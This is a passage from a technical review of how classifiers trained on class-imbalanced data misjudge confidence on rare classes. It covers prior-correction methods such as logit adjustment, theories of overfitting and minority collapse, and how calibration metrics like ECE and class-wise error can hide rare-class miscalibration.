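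Menon and colleagues measured the balanced error, which is the error rate of each class averaged over all classes, in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 27.16 | 61.64 | 53.11 | 38.66 |
| Post-hoc adjustment, $\tau = 1$ | 22.60 | 58.24 | 49.66 | 33.98 |
| Post-hoc adjustment, best $\tau$ | 19.08 | 57.90 | 49.56 | 33.80 |
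| Training-time adjustment, $\tau = 1$ | 22.33 | 56.11 | 48.89 | 33.64 |

Subtracting a constant from each logit after training gives most of the improvement on three of the four datasets, and more than half of it on CIFAR-100-LT. Much of an ordinary network's error on a balanced test set therefore comes from the training prior, not from a failure to recognise the classes. However, because these results are error rates, they show that the corrected probabilities rank the classes better, but not that the probabilities are calibrated.

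The large gain from tuning $\tau$ on CIFAR-10-LT is relevant to calibration, because dividing $z_k - \tau\log\pi_k$ by $\tau$ gives $z_k/\tau - \log\pi_k$ without changing which class comes first. Choosing $\tau$ above 1 therefore predicts the same class as softening an over-confident network with temperature scaling and then applying the exact correction. Suppose a common class with a prior of 0.9 has a logit 4 above that of a rare class with a prior of 0.1. With $\tau = 1$ the common class wins, and the rare class has a probability of 0.14. With $\tau = 2$ the rare class wins, and its probability is 0.60 under the first expression and 0.55 under the second, which is the only one of the two that is a temperature-scaled probability corrected for the prior.

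A network trained with either loss gives probabilities for a balanced population. If the real population is imbalanced, these probabilities will be too high for rare classes unless the user adds the log of each class's real prior to its logit. Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, tested several methods on ImageNet-LT test sets with different class shares. A network trained with Balanced Softmax was 52.3% accurate on a balanced test set, but 39.7% accurate when the rarest classes in training were the most common in the test set, with an imbalance factor of 50. Their own method, which includes the test prior in its correction, scored 54.7% and 51.1%.

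Applying the correction twice does harm. In the blood-test example, a second adjustment would multiply the odds by 81 and give flagged patients a disease probability of 0.99. Menon and colleagues warn against combining their two versions of the correction for this reason. Bhat and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-LT fell when they subtracted the log of the class shares from the logits of a network already trained with the adjusted loss. Ren and colleagues saw a similar overcorrection when they combined Balanced Softmax with class-balanced sampling.

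### When the network's prior differs from the label counts

Subtracting $\log \pi_k$ removes the prior exactly only if the network has learned the probabilities of the training population. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) names this the calibration assumption. One way to check it is to average a network's probabilities over its training set and compare the result with the label counts, which the stationary-point result says should agree. Zhu and colleagues did this for networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy. They report the average difference, relative to each class's true share:

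| Dataset | Common classes | Middle classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, factor 100 | +0.8% | −2.5% | −20.1% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, factor 100 | +3.8% | −17.7% | −71.6% |
| ImageNet-LT | +0.5% | −1.5% | −12.9% |

Here the networks do under-predict rare classes on their own training data, so at least one condition of the result must have failed. Zhu and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs, with randomly cropped and flipped images and with weight decay. Weight decay that also acts on the biases changes the stationary condition to

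$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{nk} = \frac{N_k}{N} - \lambda\, b_k$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. On the CIFAR datasets they used 0.0005, which is negligible for a common class. But the rarest class of CIFAR-100-LT makes up only 5 of 10,847 images, a share of 0.00046, so a bias of 0.66 would be enough to remove 72% of its average probability. A negative bias would raise the average instead. Zhu and colleagues did not separate the possible causes.

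The shortfall is often smaller than the effect of prior shift. The 30 rarest classes in CIFAR-100-LT have between 5 and 19 training images each, so they are roughly 6 to 22 times as common in a balanced test set. The shortfall of 71.6% makes their probabilities too low by a further factor of about 3.5. On ImageNet-LT, the rarest class becomes 23 times as common, but the further factor is only about 1.15.

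Bhat and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 200. They correct for it by subtracting the log of the network's average training-set probability for each class instead of the log of the class share. The two corrections would be identical at a stationary point. On that dataset, accuracy was 43.4% with ordinary cross-entropy, 48.7% with the class-share correction and 49.6% with the average-probability correction. With an imbalance factor of 10, the two corrections differed by only 0.1 points. On CIFAR-10-LT with a factor of 200, however, the class-share correction gained 1.3 points and the average-probability correction gained 2.4.

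Zhu and colleagues use their measurements to argue for Generalised Balanced Softmax, which raises the counts in Balanced Softmax to an adjustable power $\beta$. They acknowledge that this is the same loss as training-time logit adjustment with $\tau = \beta$. They compare the average probabilities of an ordinary network with those of a network trained on balanced data, both measured on the long-tailed training set. The network trained on balanced data gives the rare classes of ImageNet-LT an average 280% above their true share, because the small probabilities it gives them on more than 100,000 images of other classes add up. The ordinary network's averages depart from the class shares in the opposite direction. Zhu and colleagues approximate each departure by a power of the class size, which they describe as a heuristic, and $\beta$ is the difference between the two exponents. From this they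 can conclude only that $\beta$ should not be negative, so they choose its value by grid search, starting with values from 1.0 to 1.3.

On Places-LT, a long-tailed set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, recall averaged over the classes was 29.6% with $\beta = 1.1$, peaked at 30.7% with 1.3 and was 30.2% with 1.6. Over that range, recall rose steadily on the rare classes, from 20.4% to 29.4%, and fell on the common classes from 35.5% to 31.2%. Over five runs, the tuned $\beta$ beat Balanced Softmax by 0.7 points on Places-LT, 0.5 on ImageNet-LT and 2.4 on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 100. Zhu and colleagues describe choosing $\beta$ for Places-LT by test-set recall, which favours the tuned version in a comparison this close.

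They also measured recall rather than calibration, and a $\beta$ that improves recall can distort probabilities. With $\beta = 1.3$, the odds in the blood-test example would rise by a factor of 17.4 instead of 9. Flagged patients would get a disease probability of 0.95 although 90% are sick, and unflagged patients 0.30 although 18% are. If the original network under-predicts the disease, part of the extra increase is justified. Otherwise, it makes the network over-confident about the rare class.

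Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, prove that with unlimited data the adjusted loss gives the lowest balanced error only at $\tau = 1$. A stronger offset can still be optimal if the loss changes shape with it, as in a family of losses they propose. Their guarantee for $\tau = 1$ weakens in proportion to $1/\pi_{\min}$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the prior of the rarest class. This factor is about 2,170 for CIFAR-100-LT. The guarantee for the class-weighted losses they also propose weakens only with its square root, about 47. Both guarantees are therefore weakest when a class is very rare, which is also where Zhu and colleagues found the largest departures.

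Prior correction also assumes that test images of a class resemble its training images. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this for rare classes, because the network generalises poorly from a handful of examples and the test images of a rare class remain widely scattered in its feature space. Adjusting the prior cannot correct this, because it shifts a class's logit by the same amount for every image.

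### A comparison of losses on a 30:1 sample

Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, compared training losses under a prior shift of known size, using synthetic data with 10 classes. Sarkar thinned the training set until its largest class had 30 times as many examples as its smallest, and kept the validation and test sets roughly balanced. Sarkar then trained the same small network with each loss, using five random seeds. The results include the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the cross-entropy on test data, and the Brier score summed over all classes. Lower is better for both.

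| Loss | Average accuracy per class | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time logit adjustment | 0.629 | 1.128 | 0.517 | 0.051 |
| Balanced Softmax | 0.629 | 1.128 | 0.517 | 0.051 |
| Class-balanced cross-entropy | 0.628 | 1.158 | 0.514 | 0.058 |
| Margin loss of Cao and colleagues | 0.613 | 1.663 | 0.719 | 0.376 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.164 | 2.295 | 0.898 | 0.042 |

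Logit adjustment and Balanced Softmax agree to three decimals, as expected. Class-balanced cross-entropy, which gives examples of rare classes more weight, comes close to both. Ordinary cross-entropy has the lowest ECE in the table, but its probabilities are almost useless, since predicting 0.1 for every class would give an NLL of 2.303 and a Brier score of 0.9, nearly the same as the network's.

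Sarkar was mainly interested in three new losses, which the table omits. Two are strictly proper, meaning that only the training population's true probabilities minimise the expected loss. The third adds a temporary penalty to one of these. All three averaged about 0.16 accuracy, like ordinary cross-entropy. One included a term based on class counts, but this changed how heavily errors are penalised, not which probabilities minimise the loss. A loss minimised by the training population's probabilities needs a prior correction before its results fit a balanced test set.

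Much of the gap between 0.16 and 0.63 probably comes from how Sarkar chose the final version of each network. Sarkar kept the version with the lowest NLL on the balanced validation set. A network's NLL on balanced data can rise as it learns the imbalanced training priors, so this rule may have selected an early version of the cross-entropy network that had learned very little. Menon and colleagues' ordinary network was about 73% accurate on balanced CIFAR-10 images despite a training imbalance of 100. Sarkar also did not test post-hoc adjustment of the cross-entropy network. In Menon and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10-LT, it came within 0.3 points of adjustment during training.

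## Why does overfitting distort confidence more for rare classes?

Prior shift cannot explain every error on rare classes. Xenopoulos and colleagues found over-confidence on rare classes even though their training and test data had the same class shares. Another cause is overfitting, in which a network fits accidental features of its training examples that new examples do not share. Overfitting affects every class, but rare classes more, because the network can fit a handful of examples too closely with little penalty.

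### Training logits and test logits

*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) analyses this effect in a model simple enough to solve. An example $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Members of the rare class scatter around a point $\mu$ and members of the common class around $-\mu$, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A fraction $\pi$ of the examples belongs to the rare class. A linear classifier computes one logit, $f(x) = \beta^\top x + \beta_0$, and predicts the rare class if the logit is positive. The last layer of a two-class network is such a classifier, applied to the outputs of the earlier layers.

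The two clouds of points overlap, so no classifier can sort new examples perfectly. A classifier can still sort the training examples perfectly if $d$ is large compared with their number $n$, because among so many directions there is usually one along which accidental differences between the examples match the labels. Lyu and colleagues prove that such a separation almost always exists when $n/d$ is below a certain threshold.

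On separable data, cross-entropy has no minimum, so the weights keep growing during training, but their direction converges to the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Lyu and colleagues therefore analyse this maximum-margin classifier, with $\beta$ scaled to length 1.

For new examples, the logits of each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its centre is $s + \beta_0$ for the rare class and $-s + \beta_0$ for the common class. The signal $s = \rho\,\lVert\mu\rVert$ depends on how closely the direction of $\beta$ matches that of $\mu$: $\rho$ is 1 for a perfect match and falls as the classifier bends towards accidents of the training set. For training examples, let $y$ be $+1$ for the rare class and $-1$ for the common class, $G$ a standard normal variable and $\kappa$ the margin. Then

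$$y f(x) = \max\{\kappa,\; s + G + y\beta_0\}$$

Training examples therefore have the same logits as new ones, except that overfitting moves those that would have fallen short of the margin, or on the wrong side of the boundary, to exactly the margin.

When the classifier pushes examples to the margin, the average squared push over the training set can be at most $(1-\rho^2)\,d/n$. A push of a given size counts equally toward this limit in either class, but there are few rare examples, so large pushes for them add little to the total. The equations imply that the best intercept $\beta_0$ makes the total push equal in the two classes. If 15% of the examples are rare, the average rare example then gets a push 5.7 times as large as the average common one. This intercept is negative, which places the rare class closer to the boundary.

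The error rates on new examples, as $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, are

$$\text{Err}_{\text{rare}} = \Phi(-s - \beta_0), \qquad \text{Err}_{\text{common}} = \Phi(-s + \beta_0)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. With a signal of 1.2 and an intercept of $-0.8$, the classifier gets $\Phi(-0.4)$, or 34%, of rare examples wrong and $\Phi(-2.0)$, or 2%, of common ones. It got all its training examples of both classes right.

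Lyu and colleagues simulated 10,000 training examples in 4,000 dimensions, 15% of them rare, with $\lVert\mu\rVert = 1.75$. The training logits followed the predicted curves, and more than half of the rare examples had been pushed to the margin. Solving the equations for these settings gives approximately the following values, next to those of the classifier with the lowest possible overall error:

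| | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples at the margin | 61% | 18% |
| Training error | 0% | 0% |
| Test error | 25% | 3% |
| Test error of the best possible classifier | 10% | 1% |

Overfitting multiplies the test error of both the rare and the common class by about 2.5. The rare class starts with the larger error, because the best boundary for an imbalanced population already lies closer to it, so its accuracy falls by 15 percentage points and the common class's by only 2.

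The same pile-up appeared in real data. Lyu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on gene activity in two types of immune cell (20% of examples in the rare class), on photographs of dogs and deer (10%) and on film reviews (2%). For the photographs and reviews, the inputs were features from pretrained networks. In all three cases, the training logits fitted two truncated bell curves, and the rare class had the lower test accuracy. The theory covers only two classes and fixed features, although a three-class experiment showed similar truncation. When $n/d$ is too high for the training data to be separable, the distortion is a smooth shift of the logits that fades as $n/d$ increases.

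### How recall falls while confidence is too high

The classifier with signal 1.2 and intercept $-0.8$ has a recall of only 66% on the rare class because its boundary is in the wrong place for that class. Cross-entropy training keeps increasing its weights, so almost all its predictions, on both sides of the boundary, eventually have a confidence close to 100%. As a result, it gives the rare cases it misses a probability near 0 for their true class and near 1 for the common class.

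How this looks in a calibration study depends on the test population, as the share of correct predictions shows:

| Test population | Predictions of the rare class that are right | Predictions of the common class that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 15% rare | 84% | 94% |
| 50% rare | 97% | 74% |

If the test population has the same class shares as the training data, a classifier with confidence near 100% on every prediction is over-confident by 16 points when it predicts the rare class and by 6 points when it predicts the common class. This agrees with the over-confidence on rare classes that Xenopoulos and colleagues reported. On a balanced population, it is over-confident by 3 points when it predicts the rare class and by 26 points when it predicts the common class, so most of the over-confidence is in common-class predictions. Temperature scaling to the overall accuracy of 82% on the balanced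 population would leave the rare-class predictions under-confident by 15 points, which is the pattern Li and colleagues reported.

The classifier also predicts the rare class too seldom. Among 1,000 new cases, 150 of them rare, it predicts the rare class only 118 times, so its average rare-class probability is about 12% instead of 15%. The average is correct on its training examples, as it is for any fully fitted network with unpenalised biases. Although the average is too low on new data, the classifier is overconfident in the rare-class predictions it does make.

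### Moving the boundary

A common remedy for poor recall is margin rebalancing, which requires a margin $\tau$ times as large for rare training examples as for common ones. Lyu and colleagues prove that in their model this leaves the direction of $\beta$ exactly as it was and only moves the intercept:

$$\beta_0(\tau) = \beta_0(1) + \frac{\tau - 1}{\tau + 1}\,\kappa(1)$$

Here $\kappa(1)$ is the margin without rebalancing. Margin rebalancing therefore has the same effect as adding a constant to the rare class's logit after training. The $\tau$ that minimises the average error over the two classes makes the intercept zero, which equalises the two error rates. With a signal of 1.2, the average error falls from 18% to 11.5%. In the simulation with 10,000 examples, this $\tau$ is about 4.4.

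Rebalancing cannot restore signal that the classifier has lost to overfitting. Lyu and colleagues let the dimension, the sample size and the imbalance grow together, and found that rebalancing is unnecessary when the signal is strong and that no $\tau$ makes the classifier better than guessing when the signal is weak. At intermediate signal strengths, a classifier without rebalancing misses almost every rare case, but a suitable $\tau$ brings the errors on both classes to zero.

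Tuning the margin did not keep the probabilities calibrated. In simulations with 1,000 examples in 500 dimensions, Lyu and colleagues used the best $\tau$ for each level of imbalance. As the rare class became rarer, calibration worsened and the rare-class probabilities became more inflated. Classifiers for the film reviews showed the same trend. The researchers proved that the Brier score gets worse with imbalance even without the part that depends only on the class shares, but they showed only by simulation that the calibration error itself grows.

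The formulas explain much of the inflation. Let $t = \beta^\top x$ be the logit of a tuned classifier, whose intercept is zero. The classifier's log-odds for the rare class are $t$, but the true log-odds given $t$ are

$$2st + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The tuned classifier leaves out the last term, which depends on the class prior. At $t = 0$ it gives the rare class a probability of 0.50, while the true probability is 0.15 if 15% of cases are rare and 0.05 if 5% are. With a signal of 1.2, its average rare-class probability is 0.34 in the 15% population, about twice the true share, and 0.29 in the 5% population, nearly six times the true share.

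This inflation comes largely from a prior mismatch. Lyu and colleagues assess calibration on a population with the same class shares as the training set, but a zero intercept suits a balanced population, where the missing term is zero. Overfitting acts through the factor $2s$. As the direction of $\beta$ shifts towards chance patterns in the training set, $s$ shrinks, and a logit of a given size warrants less confidence. The size of the remaining error also depends on scaling $\beta$ to length 1. A network trained for a long time with cross-entropy has much larger weights, so its probabilities lie closer to 0 and 1 than those in the simulations.

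### Noise from common classes

With two classes and a free intercept, changing the margins moves only the boundary. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, studied any number of classes, each with its own weight vector, and found that common classes can also spoil the weights of rare ones. In their model, the number of dimensions is so large compared with the number of examples that every training example ends up at the margin. Without biases, the weight vector of class $k$ among $K$ classes then approaches

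$$w_k = \bar{x}_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \bar{x}_j$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the sum of all training examples of class $j$. If class $k$ has 25 examples and another class has 2,500, the second sum has a hundred times as many terms. The rare class's weight vector then consists mostly of the common class's examples, including their random noise.

The probability that a member of a rare class with $N_r$ examples scores higher for a common class with $N_c$ examples is approximately

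$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{a\sqrt{N_r}}{\sqrt{1 + N_c/N_r}}\right)$$

where $a$ measures how distinctive the rare class is. With $a = 0.5$ and 25 examples of each class, the error is 3.9%. Increasing the common class to 2,500 examples raises it to 40%, although the rare class has the same examples as before. Larger margins for rare classes, tuned to the class sizes, change the weight vectors in this model and reduce the error to 0.6%. In the same limit, training with biases makes plain cross-entropy even worse, because at least one class ends up with an error of 100%.

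Mor and Carmon also found that a constant offset after training works well. If all classes are equally distinctive, it is at least as good as tuned margins. But when the network has biases, the best offset grows in proportion to the number of examples in a class, not to its logarithm as in standard logit adjustment. They studied only the post-hoc version because an offset in the training loss becomes negligible once the logits grow very large.

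Simulations in 100,000 dimensions matched the formulas closely. Classifiers trained on pretrained features of CIFAR-10 images, with 500 examples in the largest class and 5 in the smallest, mostly behaved as predicted. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole pretrained network, the results matched the predictions only partly. With ten classes, their offset did slightly better than the logarithmic one, but it did worse in the two experiments with fewer classes.

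These results concern errors rather than confidence, but the model describes training that continues until the loss reaches zero, which requires logits to grow without limit. Such a network would be nearly 100% confident on the 40% of rare cases it misclassifies, so the model implies overconfidence.

### Few examples and wrong labels

Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, tested how small samples affect calibration. They cut CIFAR-100 from 500 training images per class to 50, and the network became more over-confident. Class imbalance and prior shift cannot explain this result, because the training and test sets were both balanced.

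In their theoretical explanation, they construct a population and draw two datasets from it, one 30 times as large as the other. Linear classifiers trained on either dataset have a confidence arbitrarily close to 100% on every input. The classifier trained on the larger dataset makes no errors on new data, but the other does, because the small dataset probably lacks some infrequent feature. A network's confidence thus depends mainly on how long it has trained, and its accuracy on how much data it has seen. The proof covers only this specially constructed population, so it shows that small samples can cause over-confidence but not how much to expect in practice.

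In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues reduced only half of the classes to a tenth of their images and sorted the balanced test set by true class:

| Classes | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced to a tenth | 39.6% | 72.8% |
| Full size | 84.1% | 90.9% |

Even a calibrated classifier can have a confidence far above its accuracy on true members of a rare class, so the 33-point gap on the reduced classes is not enough to establish severe over-confidence. Averaging the two rows avoids this problem and gives a confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 62% over the whole test set, so the network was over-confident by 20 points. Some of that gap comes from prior shift, since the training set was imbalanced and the test set was not.

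Wrong training labels have the opposite effect and can make a classifier under-confident. Suppose 30% of a class's training labels are wrong and a classifier with unlimited data learns to be 70% confident in that class. If the test labels are all correct, its predictions may be right every time, which makes it under-confident by 30 points. Zhao and colleagues gave random labels to 30% of the training images in half of the CIFAR-100 classes. On those classes the accuracy was 68.9% and the average confidence 62.7%, while on the others the accuracy was 76.8% and the average confidence 78.1%.

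The under-confidence depends on stopping training early. Zhao and colleagues obtained their best validation accuracy at epoch 172 with clean data but at epoch 61 with noisy labels, before the network had memorised the wrong ones. With enough further training, a large network would fit the wrong labels and become over-confident. The length of training therefore helps determine which of these opposing effects is stronger for a rare class with unreliable labels. Because the direction of the error varies between classes, Zhao and colleagues recommend fitting a separate temperature for each predicted class.

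### Confidence early and late in training

Early in training, networks typically give rare classes low probabilities for another reason. Every example contributes to the slope of the loss, so the common class dominates each step. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, trained a network on two classes with 60 common examples for each rare one. Within the first epoch, recall rose to 100% on the common class and fell to zero on the rare class.

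They prove that, for a small enough step, the loss of a class is certain to fall only if

$$1 + C\cos\alpha > 0$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the gradients of the two classes, and $C$ is the size of the other class's gradient divided by that of the class itself. For equal gradients, any angle below 180 degrees is enough. If the common class's gradient is 60 times as large, the angle must be below about 91 degrees, so even a slight conflict raises the rare class's loss. Later, the common class's gradient shrinks as the network learns that class, and the rare class starts to improve. Francazi and colleagues confirmed this explanation by scaling the gradients of both classes to the same size. The early drop disappeared when they used the whole training set at each step, and after about 200 epochs the network had passed the best result of ordinary training over 3,500 epochs.

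Other experiments found the same sequence. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), accuracy on rare training examples fell to 0% before recovering, though the effect was minimal on mildly imbalanced datasets. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) reports that, on handwritten digits with a tenfold imbalance, accuracy on the rare classes began to improve only after 100 training steps. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) describes a later "debiasing phase", in which features of the rare class begin to influence predictions.

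However, a network's probabilities early in training can be well calibrated. According to *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), networks first learn the best output that ignores the input, which for cross-entropy is the class shares. With a 60:1 imbalance, every case gets a rare-class probability of 1/61. The loss on rare examples rises from 0.69, its value at even odds, to 4.1, and recall is zero, but the probabilities are perfectly calibrated for a population with the training shares. Stopping at this stage makes the rare-class probability about 30 times too low on a balanced test set, whereas training until the network separates the data tends to give too much confidence everywhere.

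Very long training with weight decay can lower rare-class probabilities again. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) analysed a simplified network in which the feature vectors of the training examples are free variables and only the average size of the features and weights is limited. The data had several common classes of one size and several rare classes of a smaller size. As the imbalance grows, the weight vectors of the rare classes move closer together, and above a finite threshold they become identical, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. The network then gives all rare classes equal probabilities on any given input, so with five rare classes none can have a probability above 0.2, even for a training example.

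The rare classes' weight vectors also merged in real networks. In a ResNet-18 with seven common classes, this happened at an imbalance of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images. Those ratios leave one or two training images per rare class and are far above the factors of 10 to 500 in the usual long-tailed datasets. With stronger weight decay, the vectors merged at lower imbalance. Below the threshold, the probabilities of different rare classes differ but can still be close.

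At an imbalance of 1,000 on FashionMNIST, with six images in each rare class, an 11-layer network had a test accuracy on the rare classes of 15% when there were seven of them and 20% when there were five. Guessing among the rare classes alone would give 14% and 20%. Repeating the rare images in training raised the accuracies to 41% and 57%, though Fang and colleagues chose the number of repetitions based on test accuracy.

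Minority collapse should leave a network with too little confidence in any particular rare class, but this too may be a loss of information rather than a calibration error. If a collapsed network gives five rare classes a probability of 0.2 each, and the inputs that receive these probabilities are spread evenly over the five classes, each probability matches the observed frequency. The network is overconfident, however, when it assigns members of rare classes to common ones, as happened with many test images at an imbalance of 1,000.

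## Which measurements reveal miscalibration on rare classes, and which hide it?

Whether a study detects miscalibration on rare classes depends on which probabilities it compares with which outcomes, and on how it averages the differences. Most metrics average over cases, so rare classes get little weight because they have few cases.

### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error looks only at confidence. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and sort the predictions into them by confidence. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions, with an average confidence of $\text{conf}(b)$ and a share $\text{acc}(b)$ of correct ones, then

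$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Suppose a network predicts common classes 990 times, with confidence off by 0.005, and rare classes 10 times, with confidence off by 0.4. If the two groups fall into different bins, the ECE is

$$\frac{990 \times 0.005 + 10 \times 0.4}{1000} = 0.009$$

This looks excellent, but the plain average over the two groups is 0.20. The ECE can be even more misleading if the groups share a bin and the common predictions are over-confident while the rare ones are under-confident. The errors then offset each other before the formula takes the absolute value, and the ECE falls to 0.001.

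Splitting predictions by predicted class before binning them can reveal miscalibration that the overall expected calibration error (ECE) hides. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) recalibrated an ImageNet network with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of held-out predictions in the same bin. The ECE fell by nearly four-fifths, from 0.067 to 0.015, but the version computed separately for each class fell by only about one-fifth, from 0.224 to 0.181. Some of the remaining class-by-class error is probably sampling noise, because ImageNet has few test images per class.

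Splitting by predicted class does nothing for a class that the network never predicts, since that class has no predictions to examine.

Some two-class studies use "ECE" for a different quantity. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a study of tree ensembles, bins all cases by their predicted probability of the positive class and compares that probability with the share of positive cases in each bin. Ordinary ECE puts cases with positive-class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the same bin, because both predictions have a confidence of 0.9, so their errors can cancel. Binning by positive-class probability puts them in different bins, which prevents this.

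### The error of a single class

The same calculation works for the probability of one named class $k$ over all cases, whether or not the network predicts it. With $\text{prob}(b,k)$ for the average probability of the class in bin $b$ and $\text{freq}(b,k)$ for the share of those cases that belong to it, the error of the class is

$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_{b,k}}{N}\,\bigl|\text{freq}(b,k) - \text{prob}(b,k)\bigr|$$

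and the class-wise calibration error is the average over the $K$ classes:

$$\text{CE}_{\text{class-wise}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{CE}_k$$

Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, call the first quantity class-$j$-ECE. Nixon and colleagues introduced the second as static calibration error, but *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that a widely used implementation under that name instead pools the probabilities of all classes before comparing them with the outcomes, so an overestimate for one class can again offset an underestimate for another.

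In a reliability diagram for one class, a point above the diagonal means that the network is under-confident about the class, and a point below it means over-confidence. The following invented results are for a rare class with 120 members among 10,000 test cases:

| Average probability of the class | Cases | Members of the class | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 9,600 | 48 | 0.005 |
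| 0.10 | 300 | 27 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 45 | 0.45 |

The network is under-confident about the class in the first bin and over-confident in the third. The class is 2.5 times as common in the first bin as the network predicts, and 40% of its members are there, but on linear axes the point appears to touch the diagonal. Logarithmic axes make the difference visible. Lane advises placing each point at the average predicted probability in its bin instead of at the bin's centre. Using the centre would reverse the conclusion here, because the first of ten equal bins is centred at 0.05, and a point there would make the network look ten times over-confident.

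This class's error is $0.96 \times 0.003 + 0.03 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.15 = 0.0047$. That number shows neither the 2.5-fold underestimate nor the 15-point overestimate.

### The blind spot of class-wise error

If a class makes up 1% of the data and a model always gives it a probability of zero, the calibration error for that class is only 0.01. All cases fall into one bin, where the average probability is 0 and the observed frequency is 0.01. The model is as under-confident about this class as it can be, but a class that makes up half of the data gets the same error if its probabilities are one percentage point too high.

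If a network's probabilities for a class are never above the observed frequencies, its class-wise calibration error for that class cannot exceed the class's share of the data, because the differences all have the same sign and add up to the share minus the average probability. *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado, 2022) proves a bound of this kind, along with one for over-confidence, which allows errors of up to 0.99 for a class with a 1% share. Low class-wise error is therefore weak evidence against under-confidence on rare classes. On the balanced test set of ImageNet-LT, a network that gave zero probability to all 136 of the rarest classes would have an error of 0.001 on each, which adds 0.00014 to the average over 1,000 classes.

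The near-zero bin also dominates the error of each class. According to *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), an accurate classifier on a balanced test set with 1,000 classes gives about 999 probabilities near 0 for every one near 1, so the lowest bin has about 999 times the weight of the highest. The paper concludes that class-wise error mostly measures whether tiny probabilities are calibrated, and that the higher ones matter more. Which matter more depends on the use, though. In screening for a rare disease, the difference between 0.002 and 0.02 can determine whether a patient gets a further test. Class-wise error doesn't measure this well either, since a tenfold error at that level counts as a difference of only 0.018.

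The weights given to the classes can make miscalibration on rare classes easier or harder to see. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) weights each class by its frequency in the training data. On one of its datasets, where class shares range from 0.32 to 0.04, the rarest class counts an eighth as much as the most common one. Panchenko and colleagues use equal weights but remark that dividing each class's error by its share would seem more natural. Under that weighting, the model that always gives the 1% class a probability of zero would have an error of 1 on that class.

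### Bins and small samples

Equal-width bins are a poor fit for rare-class probabilities, which crowd near zero. Nixon and colleagues proposed adaptive calibration error, which sorts the probabilities for each class and divides them into $R$ groups of equal size:

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|\text{freq}(r,k) - \text{prob}(r,k)\bigr|$$

*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes this measure from adaptive ECE, which applies equal-sized bins to confidence alone. It reports that both measures depend less on the number of bins than their equal-width counterparts.

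Equal-sized groups can still hide errors in the high probabilities of a rare class. Splitting the 10,000 cases in the table above into 15 groups would put about 667 in each. The top group would contain all 100 cases from the third row, all 300 from the second and 267 from the first. Its average probability would be 0.136 and its observed frequency 0.110, so the 15-point error would appear as 2.6 points.

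Nixon and colleagues also suggested ignoring probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01, so that thousands of tiny values do not dominate the average. Lane reports that they recommend this version when there are more than 100 classes. In the example, the threshold would discard the whole first row, including the 48 members whose probabilities are too low. It therefore hides the most extreme under-confidence on rare classes.

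No choice of bins can make up for a lack of data. Suppose a network predicts a rare class 20 times and the true accuracy of these predictions is 0.5. The measured accuracy has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

Calibration errors use absolute values, so this noise does not average out to zero. Even if the network's confidence of 0.5 is exactly right, the expected gap over the 20 predictions is about 0.09, and splitting them into five bins of four raises it to 0.19. So a rare class can appear worse calibrated than a common one only because it has fewer cases.

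Comparisons between classes in real studies need the same caution. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested classifiers of clinical conditions and found substantially higher calibration error for the rare positive class than for the common negative class, with both adaptive and equal-width bins. The type of bin therefore does not explain the difference, but the smaller number of positive cases may explain part of it.

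A de-biased estimate subtracts the error expected from noise alone. For squared gaps, Lane gives the formula

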